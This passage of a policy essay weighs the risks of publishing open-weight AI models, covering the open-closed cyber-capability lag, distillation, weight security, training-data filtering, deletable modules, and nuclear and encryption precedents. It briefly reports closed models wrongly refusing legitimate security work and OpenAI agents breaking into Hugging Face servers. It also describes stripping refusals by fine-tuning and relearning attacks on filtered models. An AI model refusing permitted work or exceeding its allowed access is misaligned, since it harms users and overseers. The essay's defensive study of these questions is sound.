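| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | just under 7 |

The lowest figure comes from benchmarks that the developer picked. The rest range from about three to eight months, and the higher ones tend to come from long tasks and private tests. A lag of more than a year would be hard to reconcile with any of these figures.

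### Whether open models repeated the jump of April 2026

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July, and UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested it a few days before the weights were due to be released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* shows the model well behind the frontier, though it does not estimate the lag in months. On the 32-step test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed every step in one of its ten runs, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven.

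The difference was larger on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The test gives a model a known flaw and measures how far it gets in turning it into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In the most severe attacks, the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. The best closed models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. So in July the best open-weight model had not made the same jump.

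Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Researchers at Anthropic tested it, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" outside the control of their developers. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser component and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page.

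On this evidence, an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview's exploit-building about four months after its announcement. But Anthropic sells closed models and compared the open model with one of its own, and a broader measure suggests a longer gap. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, using an index that Epoch AI builds from several hacking tests. Counting back from August, that is January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was announced. Irregular's tests also suggest a gap of more than four months. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 realistic attack scenarios, which Help Net Security reports is the best result Irregular has seen from an open-weight model. Closed models had begun a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

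The two findings are compatible if GLM-5.3 is unusually good at building exploits and weaker at the rest of an attack. In that case, attackers who can do the other steps themselves already have most of what Mythos Preview offered, but those who want a model to carry out the whole operation will have to wait longer.

These results also cast doubt on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's estimate fell from 6–10 months to 4–7, but that drop is based on a handful of models, and Barry's later figure falls within both ranges. A safer conclusion is that the lag in hacking has stayed under a year since early 2025, even though frontier models improved unusually fast over that period.

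### Distillation and smuggled chips

The reason the lag is so short matters for policy because governments could act on some of the possible causes. In a statement Anthropic published in late July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that China makes few advanced chips, so its companies depend on American ones, many of them smuggled. He says these companies get more out of the chips by distilling American models. He thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of American ones, but not level with them. If he is right, governments could lengthen the lag by stopping the smuggling and distillation.

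Amodei was writing during a dispute over whether to restrict open-weight models. Kimi K3 had alarmed American companies and officials by coming close to the frontier at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of using safety to protect its business, which Amodei denied.

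Business Standard summarises the accusations behind his view. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team ran large-scale distillation campaigns against its Claude models, and it took the matter to the Senate Banking Committee in June. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accuses Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3 and of training it on Nvidia chips that the United States bars from export to China. Moonshot had not responded to Kratsios's accusations when Business Standard published its report.

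The accusers are a competitor and a rival government, though they could still be right. The greater problem is that even proof of distillation wouldn't show how many months it saved a Chinese developer. Anthropic can see which accounts send its models huge numbers of requests, but not what the developer did with the answers or how much worse the resulting model would have been without them.

The Decoder, a news site, thinks Kimi K3's poor hacking results support the accusations of distillation. Distillation could explain the results, because a model trained on another's answers learns least about subjects the other refuses to help with, and American developers restrict help with hacking. But a developer that had spent little effort on hacking would get the same results, and AISI and CAISI drew no such conclusion from their own data.

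Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, or 11 times as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release. Even if the cost of catching up falls 20-fold a year, as the MIRI post estimated, six months would account for only a four- to fivefold saving. Distillation, better engineering or an error in the GPT-5 estimate could explain the rest.

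OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 and was free to train it on the outputs of its best closed models. It scored 140.8, while Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which came out two weeks earlier and took almost the same compute, scored 145.8. The margins of error overlap and the companies may have had different aims, but good access to a stronger model evidently doesn't guarantee a better result than a Chinese developer can get.

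### Reasons to doubt that enforcement would widen the gap

Sayash Kapoor expects restrictions to gain a few months at most. The first of his five reasons is that the leading companies already try to prevent distillation, yet the gap has not grown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google conceal parts of their models' step-by-step reasoning so that nobody can train on it, and Anthropic refuses customers in China. Epoch's index supports him, since its change from three months to four is within the noise. Amodei could reply that some distillation still gets past these defences, and that the failure of weak measures is poor evidence that strong ones would fail.

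Kapoor also credits Chinese companies with real improvements in how they train models, which he thinks American observers discount. Cutting them off from American models might push them to innovate more. His account is plausible, but it is hard for outsiders to tell better training methods from distillation, because both produce a good model with little compute.

His third reason is that once a company has shown that a model can do something, others know that the effort is worthwhile and give it priority, even if they never use the original model. He points to models that reason at length before answering, where DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI, and to programming agents, where GLM-5.2 followed later. A rule against copying outputs would not stop this, and a developer could avoid it only by keeping its results secret.

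Better scaffolding and other improvements that need no large training run could also narrow the gap between what attackers and leading companies can do with their models, even if the gap between the models themselves grew.

Finally, Kapoor thinks that the main methods for building frontier models are well known and that job advertisements reveal much of what companies plan to do next. This is his weakest point, because developers seem to know things that others don't. Mertens and colleagues found that methods particular to one company contributed about as much to efficiency as shared ones. But their data end in March 2025, and such methods may have spread since.

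### What would decide between them

If distillation keeps the lag short, open models should be slow to acquire a capability found only in a closed model that few people can use, because there are few outputs to copy. Mythos Preview was nearly such a case. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic gave it only to trusted defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing, yet Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched its ability to build exploits within about four months. That supports Kapoor's view. But GPT-5.5, which made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview, was on sale to customers, and Z.ai may have distilled it or later models. A cleaner test would need a capability that no publicly available model had.

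The most direct way to measure how much time distillation saves would be to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with another company's outputs in the data and once without them, and divide the difference in score by the frontier's yearly progress. Chinese developers could do this at some expense. Moonshot made a similar comparison for a different purpose in October, when it tested a model with and without hacking material in its training. But a company accused of distillation has little reason to publish the result, so an outside group would have to run the experiment on smaller models and hope that the effect is similar at full scale.

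Failing that, the lag will provide evidence if the United States clamps down. A clear increase in the lag on private tests over the next generation or two of models would support Amodei, while a steady lag would support Kapoor. The result would be hard to interpret if chip controls became stricter at the same time, since either the clampdown or the chip controls could be the cause, and the two causes call for different policies.

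Suppose Chinese developers could no longer distil and had to wait until better methods made up for an 11-fold shortage of compute. If those methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated from models trained without distillation, the formula for waiting times gives a wait of about 1.3 years. If they cut it threefold a year, which is about what Mertens and colleagues found for shared methods alone, the wait would be about 2.2 years. Successful enforcement might lengthen the lag from several months to one or two years. That would give anyone preparing defences much more time, but premise (2) would still hold for any capability that stays dangerous for longer than that.

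### The decision to publish

Premise (2) also requires that someone who can build such a model chooses to release it. Companies can change their minds. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-235B in 2025, but Epoch AI lists Alibaba's later Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through a service. At least three leading developers were still publishing their models' weights in 2026.

Moonshot has begun to limit its models' hacking ability while keeping their weights open. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October, a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, the company announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to release its weights by 4 November. It had removed material about hacking from the model's training, saying that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On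 Moonshot's own hacking test, which nobody outside the company has checked, the model scored 81.0%, better than its predecessor but below the 90.5% scored by a similar version trained with the material.

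## Whether weights can be kept in, recalled or made safe to release

Once Moonshot posts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it won't be able to take them back. Premise (3), that nobody can undo a release, is the least disputed step in the argument against restriction. But it matters less if developers can keep dangerous weights from getting out, or can publish models that lack the dangerous capability and can't easily gain it.

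### Why a release is permanent

In 2026 it emerged that people had used Anthropic's Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. It could do this only because it controls the system Claude runs on. AISI notes that a developer permanently gives up these options when it publishes a model's weights.

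A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to the developer, but the developer also can't see when someone misuses the model. Publishing a corrected version later doesn't stop the misuse, because anyone can keep using the old one.

Once a model's weights are published, only safeguards built into the weights remain, and fine-tuning easily undoes the usual one, refusal training. Most people who want an unrestricted model don't have to fine-tune it themselves, because others share altered copies. On Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing open models, CBS News counted more than 8,000 models under a search term for such copies. Safeguards barely hindered AISI when it tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

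Safeguards that users can't remove can also hinder legitimate security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face tried to investigate with closed models, including Anthropic's, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

### Theft and leaks

A developer keeps control of a closed model only as long as nobody copies the weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways to steal weights. These range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing employees and breaking in with guns. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. Strong protection against one does little against the others, so a company with excellent software security may still lose its weights to a disloyal engineer.

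RAND defines five security levels that describe how well a company protects its weights, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should withstand | One of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff computers |
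| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The SL4 limit on the flow of data relies on the size of the weights, which can fill terabytes. If only one megabyte a second can leave the building, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy one terabyte, which gives the company that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts considered this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work. Their views on the top levels in general ranged from thinking that the measures in SL3 would stop anybody to thinking that no system could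 seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that any company trying would probably need help from national security agencies. Others have since begun to write a detailed specification for the level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in May 2026. Its publication is not evidence that any company has met it.

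*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review of twelve developers' policies by the research organisation METR, lists weight security among their common components. Developers do not publicly rate themselves on RAND's scale, so the available figures are other people's estimates. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most leading companies are completing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about SL3. If these guesses are right, the companies can probably resist criminals but not a determined state.

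Security has sometimes fallen below even that standard. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic launched it for selected defenders. The group reportedly used the model, which is less serious than copying its weights because Anthropic could still shut them out. RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model's weights, and arguably two. It cites Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024.

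The consequences of a theft depend on the thief. An intelligence service that steals a frontier model has good reason to keep it secret, since publishing it would give rivals the same capability. A disgruntled employee or a criminal gang is more likely to post or sell it. SL3 is therefore the most important level for keeping a capability from spreading widely, while SL4 and SL5 matter mainly for keeping it from other states. A state could still pass stolen weights to a group it supports, or lose them to another thief.

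Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) observes that nobody can lock up this knowledge as a single file, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation. A company may keep its weights safe for years while leaked knowledge helps others train an equivalent model.

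### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training mostly teaches a model to withhold what it knows, so the knowledge is still there when someone removes the refusals. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this for biology by filtering the training data.

They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 documents on risky areas of biology. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed the suspect documents to a second program, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled. That program restored nearly half of the suspect documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute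 used for training.

The researchers then trained several models from scratch, with and without filtering. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as virology and the history of biological weapons. The questions are harmless, but someone who can answer them probably also knows related, dangerous information.

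The test is flawed because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

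Next they tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered subjects. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles, which an honest user might do, did not restore the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly undid a rival safeguard that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

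This is a large improvement, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. A state or a well-funded group could do far more. The models were also small and not especially capable. A multiple-choice test measures factual recall, which is only part of what an attacker would need.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well when they were also given the relevant abstract. Adding the rival safeguard made the filtered models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

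O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can find the right text can read it himself, so the model adds little. That is true of looking up a single fact. It is less convincing for a novice who can find papers but can't understand them, or who needs help combining several into a plan.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test, perhaps because the false documents still made them familiar with the subject.

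### Testing the worst that an attacker could do

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refused harmful requests, but such tests reveal little because anyone can remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of compute but could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to remove nearly all of the larger gpt-oss model's refusals and then to make it as good as they could at biology and hacking.

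They compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps a novice create a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with web search. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

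gpt-oss scored below o3 on every hacking test, and neither model completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per task to solve three-quarters of a set of professional-level challenges. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network could not do so unnoticed.

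OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the altered model did not reach the High level in either field. Another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, so publishing gpt-oss would add little to what attackers had.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, though OpenAI probably overstated how much risk its model added, since it gave the rival open models no such extra training. But Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could take open models to a dangerous level without any one of them looking like a major step. A developer that judges each model by how much it adds therefore also needs a fixed limit that it will not cross, whatever others have published.

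Better scaffolding can also make such a test out of date. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple scaffolding and acknowledge that a more elaborate version might have got better results. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test and tighten access if the result changes. OpenAI can't restrict access to the gpt-oss weights it has released, so its original judgment has to hold for as long as they remain useful to anyone.

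The work also casts doubt on mild filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. It did not make that cut for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, yet the two models did about equally well in biology. This result may be compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of the papers on a subject. A model trained on half of them can still learn most of the facts, because papers repeat one another.

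### Modules that a developer can delete

Thorough filtering has a commercial drawback. The knowledge that helps someone make a weapon also helps a company make a vaccine. A developer may want to sell the full model to that company and publish a safer one, but with filtering it has to train a separate model for each purpose. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project by AE Studio and Anthropic, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get all of these models from one training run.

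They add small modules to each layer of the network, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer is then

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the data entering the layer, E₁ is the large core, which is always on, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Whenever the model trains on a virology text, the algorithm adjusts the virology module, but in the main experiment it adjusts the core only about half the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module. To remove it, the developer switches the module off, or deletes it before publishing the weights.

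Roland and colleagues measured the effect by testing how well a model predicts text on a subject. The model's score is the share of an ordinary model's training needed to predict that text equally well. A score of 1 means it does as well as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does as well as one stopped 60% of the way through training. The ideal score is 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes.

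One experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for any specialised kind of code. Switching modules on and off gave about the same results as training five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training compute. The method did better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels. Its average score on removed subjects was lower, at 0.60 compared with 0.85 for filtering. A filter misses an unlabelled virology paper, but this model seems to store much of the paper's content in the virology module anyway.

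Even 0.60 is far from zero, though part of that is general knowledge of language that helps with any text. Removal was more complete in larger models, across sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The larger gpt-oss model has more than 20 times as many weights as the largest model tested, and nobody has shown that the trend continues to that size.

The evidence that the removal lasts is weaker than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the missing subjects with about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland's team expects that an attacker with much more data or compute could recover some of the capability, even from a filtered model. They also don't know how the method would interact with the later training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

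In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open models safer. The main advance is that a developer no longer has to choose between a profitable model and one it can safely publish, so it has less reason to leave the dangerous knowledge in. But the developer still holds a complete copy, and anyone who steals it gets every module.

### Why biology is easier to protect than hacking

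Much of what a would-be biological attacker lacks is specific knowledge about pathogens and laboratory techniques, and a training-data filter can recognise many of the papers that contain it. If O'Brien and colleagues' findings hold for larger models, filtering would make an open model much less useful to a novice who relies on what it learned in training.

Filtering offers less protection if the model can search the web, and a developer can't stop people from connecting a downloaded model to a search engine. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their model's gains in biology to removing its refusals and letting it browse. Even so, an attacker using a filtered model would still have to find the right sources, and the model would be less likely to notice a mistake the attacker hadn't thought to ask about.

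Hacking depends more on ordinary programming. When the altered gpt-oss failed at a hacking task, it had usually mismanaged its time, misused its tools or given up on a promising approach too early, all of which also make a model a poor programmer. Browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Training on 264 hacking challenges improved results only slightly, and the improvement may have been due to chance. If adding specialised material helps so little, removing it would probably hinder an attacker little. Developers will also keep improving the general skills because customers pay for them.

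Moonshot's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the same, since leaving out hacking material lowered the model's score by only about a tenth. This gained some time, perhaps until the next model or two.

The cybersecurity module that Roland and colleagues built is not strong evidence to the contrary. They trained it on research papers about security, but used most ordinary code to train the core. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting the text of such papers, but they did not test whether it also became worse at finding flaws in software. They accept that if a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method.

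### Developers who don't take part

A company that filters out dangerous biology protects the public only until one equally advanced rival releases a model without the filter.

Filtering is at least easy to adopt, since it adds less than 1% to training compute and only a handful of companies publish models near the frontier. Amodei, who wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, says in Anthropic's statement that the tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. Such an agreement is best made while few companies can train a model that gives a novice real help with a biological weapon, since more would have to join as training costs fall.

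## Comparisons with nuclear material and encryption

People who want a global agreement on dangerous AI models often cite the control of nuclear weapons. Their opponents tend to cite encryption, which the US government tried to restrict for decades before largely giving up around 2000. Both precedents bear on premise (4), that rules strong enough to stop a capability from spreading are unworkable or intolerable. Each side has picked the case that suits it, so it is more useful to ask why nuclear weapons were easier to control than encryption.

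### What makes a technology controllable

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares how governments handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that they had far more success with physical things than with knowledge or software, and that control tended to fail once the people involved stopped agreeing on its purpose. His study and other comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons suggest six properties that make a technology easier to control:

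- It requires a scarce physical input.
- Outsiders can detect its production.
- Only a few suppliers can provide what it needs.
- The technology changes slowly, so a rule written today still covers the danger in ten years.
- Civil and military uses look different.
- The states that matter agree that its spread is dangerous.

### Enriched uranium

A uranium bomb depends on uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Raising that share, called enrichment, takes a large industrial plant. The degree of enrichment shows what the uranium is for. According to *Governability-By-Design*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, weapons-grade uranium is enriched above 90%, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, applies its strictest safeguards from 20%. A 2015 agreement limited Iran to 3.67%.

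A country that knows how to build a nuclear bomb still can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium, so these materials are a bottleneck. At first, the United States also tried to control the knowledge. A 1946 law forbade Americans to share even industrial nuclear information with other countries, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Vermeer observes that later efforts concentrated on things governments could watch, such as nuclear material, tests and missiles.

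Nuclear weapons programmes are hard to hide. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, notes that satellites, earthquake sensors and air samples can all reveal one. The distinction between civil and military use is also fairly clear. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe arrangements the United States pursues with nearly 50 countries, in which the partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium itself. The distinction is not perfect, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can go on to enrich it for bombs, which is one reason inspectors have to keep coming back.

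The United States and the Soviet Union also both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, despite their Cold War rivalry. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a tacit partnership between them that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States that had already tested nuclear weapons promised not to share the technology, and the others could still use nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) calls the resulting system "essentially an export cartel", which works only because outsiders can't easily get the material elsewhere.

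In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer counts only ten that have ever had them, although dozens could have. One of the ten, South Africa, gave them up. Controls probably don't explain the whole difference, since Kennedy's figure was a guess and some countries may never have wanted the weapons. Koonin concludes that the system of controls slowed the spread without preventing it, and worked only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states. Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded inspectors for a time. Acton (2016), in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, judged the system remarkably successful but under growing stress, and considered the prospects for strengthening it bleak.

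Narayanan and Kapoor write in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has also taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. In June 2025, ten years after Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow.

### If the uranium needed kept shrinking

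Toner uses a thought experiment to show how much nuclear control depends on slow technical change. She imagines that bombs need less and less uranium, and that the uranium needs less and less enrichment. At first, governments can still track large quantities of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land could make a bomb, and governments would have to monitor all of them. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

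Suppose a bomb initially took 25 kilograms of enriched uranium, and this amount fell sixfold a year, about as fast as the cost of catching up with an AI model may be falling. After five years, a bomb would take about three grams. Inspectors would have to look for a pea-sized piece of uranium, even though it would still be a physical material and every government might still want to control it.

The example is too pessimistic about AI in one way, because uranium is in the ground everywhere, whereas advanced chips come from a few factories. It is too optimistic in another way, because even in Toner's imaginary world every bomb needs its own uranium, while any number of attackers can use a single published model.

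### Export controls on encryption

Until the 1970s, hardly anyone outside government used encryption in the United States. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried to stop public funding for the research and warned the organisers of a scientific symposium that they would be breaking arms-export rules. After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA began talks with universities in 1979, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

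That agreement weakened as banks, shops and hospitals began to need encryption. The government classed it as a munition and would not let companies export strong products unless the authorities could obtain a spare key. But programmers needed no scarce material to write such products, and foreign companies could sell theirs without the same restrictions.

In 1993, federal prosecutors began investigating the American programmer Philip Zimmermann after his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, appeared on the internet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, exporting the program without a licence was a felony, though Zimmermann said other people had put it online. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that the prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996. They gave no reason, and one of them warned against concluding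 that the internet was now free for export.

Later that year, a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. New legislation and court cases based on the constitutional right to free speech weakened the export controls, and the Clinton administration relaxed them by the turn of the millennium. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that the government gave up its plan for spare keys mainly because the technology industry said the plan would hold back its growth abroad.

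Encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking. Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that determined users, probably the ones the government worried about most, got it anyway. American companies lost sales to foreign competitors, and people in the United States had weaker protection. Some products included a deliberately weak "export-grade" option, and security flaws connected with it were still turning up in 2023, more than 20 years after the government lifted most of the controls.

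Encryption is an imperfect comparison for AI because it mainly protects its users, and Vermeer considers the security risks from its spread smaller than those people fear from AI. The government lost some ability to listen in on communications when encryption controls failed, whereas many people could die if controls failed on a model that helps people make pathogens. The encryption case is therefore better evidence that software is hard to contain than that trying to contain it is not worthwhile.

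### Instructions for making bombs

American lawmakers faced a similar problem after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995. Within hours of the attack, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on such instructions. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Senate passes bill restricting speech on bomb-making* (1995), her first draft would have punished anyone who distributed information they had reason to know could be used to make a bomb. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union said this would have covered newspapers that described the Oklahoma City bomb.

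The version that the Senate passed in June 1995 applied only to people who intended or knew that the information would be used for a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), negotiators from the two houses of Congress replaced it with a study, which the Justice Department finished in 1997. The department found that anyone could easily get detailed instructions from reference books, underground publications and the internet, and that the Constitution would not allow a general ban. But it supported a narrower law, which Congress passed in 1999. That law punishes someone who distributes instructions intending them to be used for a violent federal crime, or who gives them to a person they know is planning one.

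So a proposal to restrict information became a law against knowingly helping a criminal. A similar law for AI would cover someone who prepares a model for a terrorist group, but not a company that publishes weights for general use and knows of no specific plot. To stop that company, a government would need a law closer to Feinstein's first draft. It could argue that a model does more than a manual because it can answer questions and correct mistakes. The comparison is also weaker for a dangerous model that nobody has yet published, because instructions for bombs were already in libraries when Congress tried to act.

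### Chips resemble uranium, and weights resemble code

AI involves both physical goods and software, so neither precedent fits it completely. Advanced chips are the closest thing to enriched uranium. AI Frontiers notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Published weights are more like encryption software, since anyone can copy them and send them abroad.

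| Property | Enriched uranium | Encryption software | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Yes | No | Yes | Only for training |
| Detectable production | Yes | No | Yes, but not what buyers use them for | Only the largest training runs |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes, for now | Until someone publishes them |
| Slow technical change | Yes | Hardly matters | No | No |
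| Clear civil-military line | Mostly | No | No | No |
| States agree | Mostly | No | No | No |

Koonin rejects even the comparison between chips and uranium. Chips are on general sale, he says, and a data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, so inspectors would have nothing to find. This is convincing for a modest model that someone can train on rented machines, but less so for a frontier model, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A government could find a site that large, but it would need access to the computers or their records to learn what they were doing.

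Restricting chips is also less effective than restricting uranium, for reasons that matter more over time. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies may eventually match the leading chip suppliers, partly because export controls give them a reason to try, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given model. Most importantly, running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so restricting chips does little once someone has published the weights.

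Once model weights are published, the comparison with encryption software is almost exact, and Vermeer warns policymakers against relying on control over the distribution of either. Before publication, weights are harder to copy and recreate. Protesters in the 1990s could print the code of a leading encryption method on a T-shirt, and a good programmer could write a working version from a published paper. Frontier weights can fill terabytes and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce. A dangerous capability may therefore exist for a short time at only one or two companies, and a government knows which ones, an advantage it never had with encryption.

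AI Frontiers describes another difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, whereas the value of AI increases gradually as models improve. This is a good point about competition between states, but misuse is closer to the nuclear case because it requires a fixed level of capability.

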